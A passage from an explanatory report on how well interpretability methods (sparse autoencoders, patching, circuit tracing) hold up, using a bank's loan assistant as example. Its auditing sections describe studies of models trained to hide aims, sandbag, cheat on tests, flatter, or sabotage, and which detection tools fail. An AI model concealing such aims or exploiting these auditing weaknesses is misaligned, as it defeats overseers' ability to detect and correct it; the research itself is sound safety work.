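The version that matched full training on causal editing is also the least random of the three. Its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from where they started. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, and a 37-degree turn can bring it to a cosine of 0.6 with that feature (1 would be a perfect match). Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a dictionary has practically no chance of containing an arbitrary feature's exact direction, but it may still contain many rough approximations. They answer this objection better with a stricter run that allowed turns of only 18 degrees, in which the causal editing score fell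 only from 0.73 to 0.68.

The label score also calls for caution because it depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and the almost-fixed version had a fully trained encoder. The version with a random encoder is the fairer control, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7.

Full training did usually help. Across two language models and three layers, fully trained autoencoders explained more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, though with only three training runs per version. But the standard tests barely separated them from random ones, so a high score on one of these tests is weak evidence that the features are real. One reason is that the dictionaries for Gemma 2 had 73,728 features each, and among so many a few will match almost any concept by chance.

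Researchers who work on autoencoders have largely accepted this kind of criticism but dispute the cause of the problem. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the earlier finding about random networks valid but attributed part of the effect to the automatic labelling procedure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests, and concluded that two of its measures should be abandoned and that the rest are noisier and worse at telling dictionaries apart than researchers had thought. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of the evaluations, not a verdict on autoencoders. Whether the fault lies in the autoencoders or the evaluations, a reviewer who is offered a label score of 0.90 by a supplier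 should ask what a partly random dictionary scored on the same test.

A null test takes more computing time for an autoencoder than for a probe, because every null version needs its own training run. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each autoencoder, so a null test with 20 versions would take about 240 hours. A developer can afford that, but an outside assessor perhaps cannot.

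### Features and mechanisms that researchers planted

A null test can show that a method reports things that are not in the network. To test whether the method also detects what is there, researchers need a network whose workings they already know.

Korznikov and colleagues built a control test for autoencoders using artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions to serve as the true features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. Nobody knows these two numbers for a real model.

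When every feature was equally common, the design called TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones.

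A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss nearly everything rare, which matters if it is used to look for rare and dangerous behaviour. TopK did better, but its advantage may be limited to the artificial data. On real activations, partly random versions of TopK came as close to the trained version as partly random versions of the other designs did to theirs. The invented features also appeared independently of each other, unlike real concepts, although TopK again came first in a further test with correlated features.

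A compiled transformer contains both features and computation, whereas invented activations contain only features. Researchers write a short program, such as one that sorts a list, and a compiler such as Tracr converts it directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They then know what every part does and can check an explanation against the program. However, compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on a trained model.

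MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to real use. It scores methods on finding the components that matter for a task, and on finding where a model represents an intermediate quantity. On the second, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Most of MIB's models learned their tasks in normal training, so the complete correct answer isn't known for them, and MIB uses interventions on the models to score methods instead.

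In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained hidden rules into a real language model. They made 720 versions of a small Gemma 2 model, each of which answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, when given ten facts. Each version had its own rule, which used between one and four of those facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool.

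The researchers also controlled what the models revealed about themselves. A third of the models had learned to state their real reasons, a third gave no reasons, and a third confidently gave reasons unrelated to the rule. Without this control, a tool might seem to reveal a model's internal workings when it only helps the agent get information the model would have given anyone who asked. The table shows the percentage of decisions that agents predicted correctly.

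| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | Honest models | Silent models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| A vote among possible rules, without an AI agent | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

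Asking the models worked best when they were honest, but only methods based on gradients helped when they were silent or misleading. A gradient measures how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea. Autoencoder features and circuit tracing added nothing reliable. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. Gradient scores were high for the facts the rule used, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts the text mentioned. The autoencoder's scores picked out the relevant facts no better than chance. The autoencoders were ready-made ones for Gemma 2, built before the rules were planted, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

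The gradient results look less impressive beside the last row of the table, which gives the score of a simple program with no access to the model's internals. The program considered many possible rules of the right form, kept those that fitted the ten decisions, and took a majority vote. For misleading models, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Knowing the form of the rule helped almost as much as access to the internals, but an auditor of a natural model seldom knows what form to look for.

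### Auditing games

In the best-known auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even where the scoring was wrong. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and some of them used sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only converse with the model. Because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, the result does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Anthropic has since released an open copy of the model, so other teams can try their tools on it.

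People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents as auditors. In *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agents found hidden problems but left a person to review many suspicious transcripts. Researchers can run agents through the same game hundreds of times and change only the tools. Karvonen and colleagues use this to measure uplift, which is how much more often an agent succeeds with a tool than without it.

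Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and cheating on programming tests. They planted each one in two ways, with sample conversations that displayed it or with invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method, which produced 56 models. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which had ten guesses per game.

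With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of games. The best tools also worked without access to the target's internals. They used a helper model to write varied prompts that took the target out of its usual role, for instance by making it continue raw text or write the user's next message, and they raised success to between 52 and 58 per cent. No tool that read or altered activations did as well. Those tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, raising average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but made the auditor slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confession. One of them, which pushed the target towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent because the target began to confess to faults it did not have and the auditor pursued them.

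Autoencoder features can help an auditor, but the auditor does not always use them well. One model was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The plain auditor detected this in 1 of 16 games. When guided by autoencoder features about governance and regulation, it succeeded in 8, although it succeeded in 15 with one of the outside tools. In another model, the features pointed clearly to the format of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never guessed that the model was cheating on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use such evidence. Improving a tool by its developers' own measure may also not make it more useful to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing found that natural language autoencoders improved on all their auditing tasks early in training, but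 that extended training made them worse at some.

Most of these games assume that there is something to find, but a real auditor also has to recognise a harmless model. In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Jordan and Joseph describe a game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. A blue team received five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes for deception, it had classified one of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from coin flips. It was more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. When the team was later allowed to train the models further, it classified two correctly. Five models are too few to give a reliable success rate, but confident false alarms on all three harmless models are a serious warning about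 probes that nobody has tested on harmless models.

The outcome was better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), where a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the result covers only the easier problem of catching overt sabotage. Hints also make auditing easier. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), auditors had to decide which of two models was compromised. With hints about the harmful behaviour, one method identified the compromised image classifier every time. Auditors of language models needed hints to make any progress.

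In these games, interpretability tools sometimes beat plain questioning but seldom beat well-designed questioning. The evidence for them is strongest on models trained to conceal a specific secret. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and these oracles outperformed every other interpretability tool on the secret-keeping models.

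### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A method that finds planted behaviours may be detecting traces of the training used to plant them. Researchers usually add a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which leaves traces that tools can detect even when the model processes unrelated text. Behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more thinly through the model.

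Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily tools find it. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military context. They planted each quirk in two small models, using seven training methods. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then come from the training method rather than the quirk's strength.

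Activation oracles, given activations from unrelated text, led to the right answer for the planted models 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then trained fresh models only on the planted models' answers. These students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the oracles' success fell to 16.3 per cent. It fell to 10.8 per cent for models that had acquired the quirk during a normal stage of training, when the researchers altered some of the ordinary training data. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference for the one quirk they checked, so chance in training is unlikely to explain these gaps. The oracles may do better on the planted models because the narrow training examples have an unnatural style, which the models absorb together with the quirk, while students see only the teacher's normal way of writing.

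No simple rule predicted which models would be hard. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, a common way to make planted models more realistic, lowered the oracles' success in some cases and raised it in others. The ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to the next, and sometimes between the two base models. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Most of the best scores came from comparing a planted model with the same model before planting, and a bank that buys a finished assistant may not have the earlier version.

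The models in this study had about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models or for deception. But the direction of the result agrees with Karvonen and colleagues, who found that similar tools did not help with odd behaviour from ordinary use.

Zhong and colleagues defend planted tests by arguing that a method that fails on a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to succeed on a subtle aim in a large one. Failure on a planted case is therefore more informative than success, as long as the method had a fair chance. Success is stronger evidence when it holds across several ways of planting the behaviour, a check that both Szablewski and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend. It is also stronger when the auditors had to recognise harmless models as harmless.

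The bank could ask its supplier for a similar test. The supplier would train a known refusal rule into several copies of the loan assistant, using different methods, and mix them with unaltered copies. A team that did not know which copies had the rule would search for it, once with the supplier's interpretability method and once only by questioning the copies. If the team did better with the interpretability method, the bank would know that the method can find that kind of rule in that model.

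## Interventions inside the model

To test the supplier's claim that the "financial distress" feature drives refusals, researchers need to change that feature inside the loan assistant. The result depends on which part of the model they change, what they replace it with and how they measure the output, so two competent teams can disagree about the same model.

### The patching score

Activation patching compares three runs of a model. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in the first run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in the second. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but researchers replace the activation at one layer and one word position with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to cause the shift.

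Researchers usually call the run that shows the behaviour the clean run and the other one the corrupted run. They often measure the output as a logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before it turns scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two words. Lan and colleagues give the usual patching score, in which F is the output measure:

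patching score = F(corrupted run with the clean activation) − F(corrupted run)

Suppose the bank's technical team runs the loan assistant on a letter that mentions two missed payments (the clean run), then on the same letter with "missed" changed to "early" (the corrupted run). F is the logit of "refuse" minus the logit of "approve". It is 3.0 in the clean run, or odds of about 20 to 1 for refusal, and −1.0 in the corrupted run, or odds of nearly 3 to 1 for approval. When the team copies the "financial distress" feature's value from the clean run into the corrupted run, F rises to 2.0.

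patching score = 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0

share of the gap recovered = 3.0 / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75

The feature recovers 75 per cent of the gap between these two letters. Another component on the same route might also recover 75 per cent by itself, so the remaining 25 per cent is not the rest of the model's share. Barez and colleagues add that the percentage recovered can fall below 0 or rise far above 100, and is erratic when the clean and corrupted scores are close together.

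The team can also patch in the opposite direction, copying the corrupted value into the clean run to see how far F drops. If either of two features is enough for a refusal, restoring one brings the refusal back, but corrupting one changes nothing. If a refusal requires both features, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one prevents the refusal. A supplier who reports only one direction therefore gives incomplete evidence.

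Path patching applies the same idea to a single connection, so only one receiving component gets the changed activation. A large model has too many connections to patch one by one, so many researchers use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients. This method needs only two forward runs and one backward run, but it can miss effects that are not proportional to the size of the change.

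### What a circuit has to do

Five criteria are common for judging whether a set of components is the circuit for a behaviour.

| Criterion | What it requires | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The behaviour fails without the circuit | Ablate the circuit and keep everything else |
| Sufficiency | The circuit produces the behaviour alone | Ablate everything outside the circuit |
| Faithfulness | The circuit does what the full model does | Ablate everything outside the circuit and compare its outputs with the model's |
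| Completeness | The circuit contains every part the model uses for the task | Remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and compare the damage, or remove the whole circuit and look for remaining ability |
| Minimality | The circuit contains no idle parts | Remove one part of the circuit at a time and check that the match with the model gets worse |

Barez and colleagues turn the first two into scores:

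necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / performance of the full model)

sufficiency = performance of the circuit alone / performance of the full model

If the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, and ablating the circuit reduces it to 0.6, the circuit accounts for 2.4 of the 3.0, a score of 0.8. If the circuit alone reaches 2.4, its score on that test is also 0.8. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets with the same number of components. They also recommend measuring specificity, the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the target behaviour. For example, ablating a feature might stop the loan assistant from refusing because it stops the assistant from writing sensible English.

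"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning in this table than elsewhere in the field. A circuit can match the model's outputs but compute them differently. Some papers also require a faithful circuit to be necessary, so a reviewer who reads that a circuit is "90 per cent faithful" should check which experiment produced the number.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which one person hands something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the correct name's logit was higher by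 an average of 3.56.

A model can solve the task by finding all the names so far, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that appeared to carry out this procedure. One group detects that "John" has occurred before. A second group uses this signal to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John", so that they copy the remaining name to the output.

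"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output. Path patching first identified the heads with the largest direct effect on the two names' logits, then the heads that influenced those. The paper also tested the heads' proposed roles. If a name mover copies names, its weights should turn the internal representation of a name into a high score for that name. The right name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

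Wang and colleagues isolated the circuit of 26 attention heads by replacing the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name had occurred twice but kept the grammar. The circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. They reported that the circuit failed their hardest tests, and that they had left the model's other main components, its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), intact. The model could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads do not perform it alone.

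Later studies confirmed parts of this account. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced the same task with sparse autoencoder features and found groups of features that matched the main groups of heads. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found that information about which name comes first emerges mainly in the layer Wang and colleagues had identified, and that the two heads already singled out there mattered most. But patching those two heads together gave the predicted answer less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the layer's whole output. The original account therefore identified important heads but described their separate roles too neatly.

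Tests on the original type of sentence also don't show whether the explanation holds for other prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that circuit studies had seldom examined prompts outside the format that researchers used to find the circuit. Some of its own prompts repeat both names, so the simple procedure would discard both and have no name left to output.

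### How the measurement changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways. Scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent, depending on the method. The method they considered closest to the original hypothesis ablated connections instead of whole heads and distinguished between word positions. Its median score was well over 100 per cent. If Wang and colleagues had seen such scores, they might have included different connections.

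The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. An average can also hide large errors that cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that for some prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the model's logit difference.

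The choice of ablation also changes what the circuit has to do. If researchers set the components outside the circuit to zero, the circuit must include the components that the model uses to predict that a name comes next. If they use averages from similar sentences instead, the ablation preserves that information, and the circuit only has to choose the right name. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that no circuit is best for a set of prompts until someone specifies the ablation.

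The bank faces the same problem when it picks a corrupted letter. Changing "missed" to "early" tests what the assistant does with payment history, while swapping in another applicant's letter also changes the income, the tone and the length. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of metric, such as logits or probabilities, can reverse the ranking of components. A ranking that holds across several kinds of corrupted letter and more than one metric is much better evidence than a single high score.

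### Circuits against statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with pass-or-fail tests and applied them to six published circuits. They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other on a random prompt.
- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
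- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that researchers have added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
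| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs are a useful check on the tests because their circuits are known, and the tests accepted them. Failing the equivalence test does not necessarily mean that a circuit performs much worse. The test counts how often the circuit does better or worse, not by how much, so a circuit that was slightly worse on every prompt would fail. Passing is also limited evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

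Their looser tests compared the circuits with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so researchers had clearly found real structure. But both circuits also included unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on the match.

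A large performance drop after ablation, though popular as evidence, cannot establish by itself that a circuit is good. In one experiment, replacing the activations of either of two GPT-2 circuits with activations from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing those of the entire model.

### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether researchers would find the same circuit again with slightly different data. For three tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats. They ran the whole discovery procedure on each and compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard index:

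Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The average was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have that index if they shared about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average of 0.799, though this figure leaves out one of the three tasks. Generating new prompts of the same kind gave 0.790. The Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 circuits, which suggests that these methods may be less reliable on larger models.

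Changing the method had a stronger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the later-year task. Each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on about 80 per cent of prompts, but the two shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Either would have looked acceptable in a paper that reported only its score. The theory of identifiability covers deeper reasons why several circuits can fit equally well.

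The lowest index, 0.071, deserves less weight because it comes from two tiny circuits that barely work, and there is little reason to expect such circuits to resemble each other. Both are for the indirect-object task in the same model, and both disagreed with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts.

Part of the variation comes from the models. When Méloux and colleagues calculated patching effects exactly in GPT-2, a connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With the gradient approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. Their circuits all came from this family of approximations, so slower methods might do better. The index also gives trivial and vital connections equal weight. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Two circuits of 100 connections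 each would have to share about 89 to reach 0.8.

### Activations the model never produces

Patching can put a model into a state that no real input would cause. For example, the model may never produce the average of many activations on its own, or combine one run's feature with another run's context. Its later behavior may then be an artifact of the intervention.

According to the summary in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that such departures are common across several intervention methods but harmless in some conditions. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but harmful if it activates a route that the model never uses on real inputs, because the patch then has a large effect that doesn't reflect how the model normally works.

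*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, tries to flag these cases. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to a component's normal activations and calculates how far each patched activation lies from the centre. It flags any patch beyond a distance of 2, and labels a flagged patch harmful if it produces at least a tenth of the original difference in output.

The first rule will flag nearly everything unless users adjust its threshold, because the typical distance under the library's formula grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. An ordinary activation with 64 dimensions, for example, lies at a distance of about 8. The second rule then rejects the patches with large effects, which are the ones researchers are looking for. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* takes a better approach by building cases in which the harmful interventions are known and scoring detectors on them.

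A stricter approach is to change how developers train models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model was trained on inputs or states altered in the same way. Ordinary language models have had no such training, so most patching results would not meet this standard.

### Redundant paths and counterweights

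Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2's name movers, the attention heads that copy names to the output, and found that other heads took over the copying. They called these heads backup name movers. Later researchers found similar compensation, called self-repair, in other models. When this happens, ablation underestimates the original component's contribution, and ablating only the backup can make it look as if it does nothing in normal operation.

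Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already present before the ablation. Suppose a main component adds 5 to the logit difference and another component, a counterweight, responds to it by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. When researchers remove the main component's signal, the counterweight's contribution also returns to zero. The total falls from 3 to 0, so the ablation measures the main component's contribution as 3 instead of 5, although no component has started compensating in response to the ablation.

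To test this, they asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then fitted a straight line to the contribution of each later component:

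contribution = baseline + γ × λ

A counterweight has a negative slope, γ. A true backup that switched on only after a large loss would produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads behaved as counterweights, which suggests that at least some of the circuit's apparent backup was active all along.

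The evidence for gradual responses is good within this range, but it comes from one true-or-false task and one older circuit. The researchers also chose components whose weights favoured words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. A single ablation measures the response at only one strength, and with zero or average ablation the experimenter doesn't choose that strength. A supplier should therefore vary the strength and report how other components respond.

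### Directions that open an unused path

To test a feature that combines several neurons, researchers patch only the part of an activation that lies along the feature's direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argued that such a patch can produce the right output by a path the model does not normally use.

Their toy network copies its input to its output through three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 receive the input, while unit 2 receives nothing and stays at 0. The output is twice the value of unit 2 plus the value of unit 3, so only unit 3 carries the input to the output. With an input of 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1) and the output is 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. With an input of 5, they hold (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

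If we patch the second run into the first only along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, the units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch transfers the second run's answer exactly, although neither unit 1 nor unit 2 contributes to the normal calculation. Unit 1 carried the information, and the patch moved it into unit 2, where it could affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported examples in GPT-2's indirect-object task and in factual recall. Their check splits a direction into a part that can affect the next layer and a part that can't. If patching only the first part has much less effect than patching the whole direction, they suspect an illusion.

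In their January 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks spread information across neurons. They also argue that the check would reject the correct answer. In the toy network, patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only its readable part changes it to 1.8.

That counterexample is weaker than it looks. The readable part is shorter than the original direction, and Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales it to full length. They expect rescaling to widen the gap, but in this network it raises the output from 1.8 to 5 and closes the gap. The rescaled check would also pass the misleading mixture of units 1 and 2, so the toy network cannot settle the dispute.

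Their objections to the experiments are stronger. In GPT-2's MLP layers, the patched directions produced the predicted name at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although one of them reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent. A logit difference can halve without changing the model's choice, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the experiment on facts, the researchers fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do no more than produce that answer.

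Wu and colleagues show that the evidence for such effects in real models was thin, but the toy example still proves that a patch can change a model's output without using the pathway the model normally uses. Even if the bank's supplier can control refusals by pushing a direction, it still has to show that the assistant uses that direction on ordinary letters. At a minimum, the supplier should fit the direction on some letters, test it on others, and count changed decisions as well as changed logits.

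### What patching assumes

Lin and Liu list three identification assumptions behind patching. Each corresponds to a way in which the bank's result could mislead:

1. **Circuit completeness.** The components under study account for all the causal routes. If the assistant can also refuse through a second feature, turning down "financial distress" may leave many refusals in place.
2. **Pathway exclusivity.** The patch does not activate a route that is normally dormant. If it does, the assistant may refuse because of the patch and for no reason that applies to real letters.
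3. **Metric sufficiency.** The output measure captures the behaviour in question. The logits of "refuse" and "approve" would miss a feature that makes the assistant send the application to a human.

No single experiment tests all three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A supplier with all four has answered many of the obvious objections, but the model could still produce the behaviour by a second route.

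The ladder of causation, which Joshi and colleagues apply to refusals, also limits what a team can claim from its results. A probe supports only the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer. If patching the layer changes how often the model refuses, the team can claim that intervening there changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is "the" refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Counterfactual evidence supports the claim that a particular change would have produced a refusal on one prompt. Extending that claim to other prompts requires a model of how the parts interact.

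The bank's compliance team needs the last kind of claim for each refused applicant. If the team has access to the model, it can easily rerun the same letter with the feature turned down and see whether the decision changes. The rerun shows how changing that activation affects the decision, but it doesn't show whether the edited activation corresponds to the same applicant without financial distress.

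### Attribution graphs in newer models

For larger models, researchers increasingly trace features instead of attention heads. In the main method, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs that uses sparse features, run one prompt through it, and draw a graph of which features influenced which others. This attribution graph is easier to read than a circuit of heads. However, the replacement only approximates the MLPs. The calculation also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph leaves out how features affect them.

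A graph can describe the replacement model perfectly and still be wrong about the original. Testing the graph inside the replacement would be circular, so researchers need to intervene on the original model, as Anthropic's team did when it swapped Texas for California. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this systematically for FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator. It ablates one source feature at a time in the original model and compares the effect on a target feature with the influence the graph predicted. It reports agreement similar to that in earlier work on a language model, although the two tests differed. The 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so the result may not hold for typical features.

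Interpreting the graphs has also depended on people's judgement. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this step by grouping features according to what activates them and what they affect, then having language models write and score the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found groups behind the model's response to a prompt that tricked it into giving harmful advice, and could steer the model using those groups. Steering is good evidence that the groups can influence the advice, but the dispute over directions applies here too.

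Benchmark scores for finding a model's important components are rising quickly, but a high score can come from a circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports improvements of 46 to 343 per cent over the next-best method on tasks from the MIB benchmark and some added tasks. The main score is the average share of the model's logit difference that remains when only the highest-ranked components are kept, in circuits ranging from 0.1 per cent of the components to all of them. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, but the second-placed method scored 1.95. A reviewer who wants to know how the model works should therefore also ask how closely the circuit matches it.

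## What theory and proof can guarantee

More measurement does not always settle which explanation of a model is right. The two Llama circuits that shared only three connections but had similar scores might have scored alike in a larger sample too. Identifiability is whether the available evidence singles out one explanation among the candidates. Researchers have studied it in networks small enough to analyse completely, and some have also proved theorems about what a model or a circuit will do.

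### Two explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyzes a very small network with one input, which is on or off. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if A or B is on. When the input is on, both units are on, so removing either one leaves the output on.

Suppose a network has two interchangeable units, A and B, and researchers test each circuit for faithfulness by switching off everything outside it. The circuit containing only A matches the full network perfectly, and so does the circuit containing only B, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Preferring smaller circuits makes the problem worse, because it rules out the circuit with both units, which is the only complete account. It also doesn't settle the choice between A and B. Swapping them would leave the network unchanged, so no rule that treats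 interchangeable units alike can choose one over the other.

Researchers can choose between the tied explanations by forcing one unit on or off. An explanation that leaves a unit out predicts that forcing it has no effect. The table shows how often each explanation predicts the wrong output if the input is on half the time.

| Explanation | No intervention | A forced off | A forced on | B forced off | B forced on | Average |
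|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| A alone | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| B alone | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For example, forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, but "B alone" predicts that it stays off.

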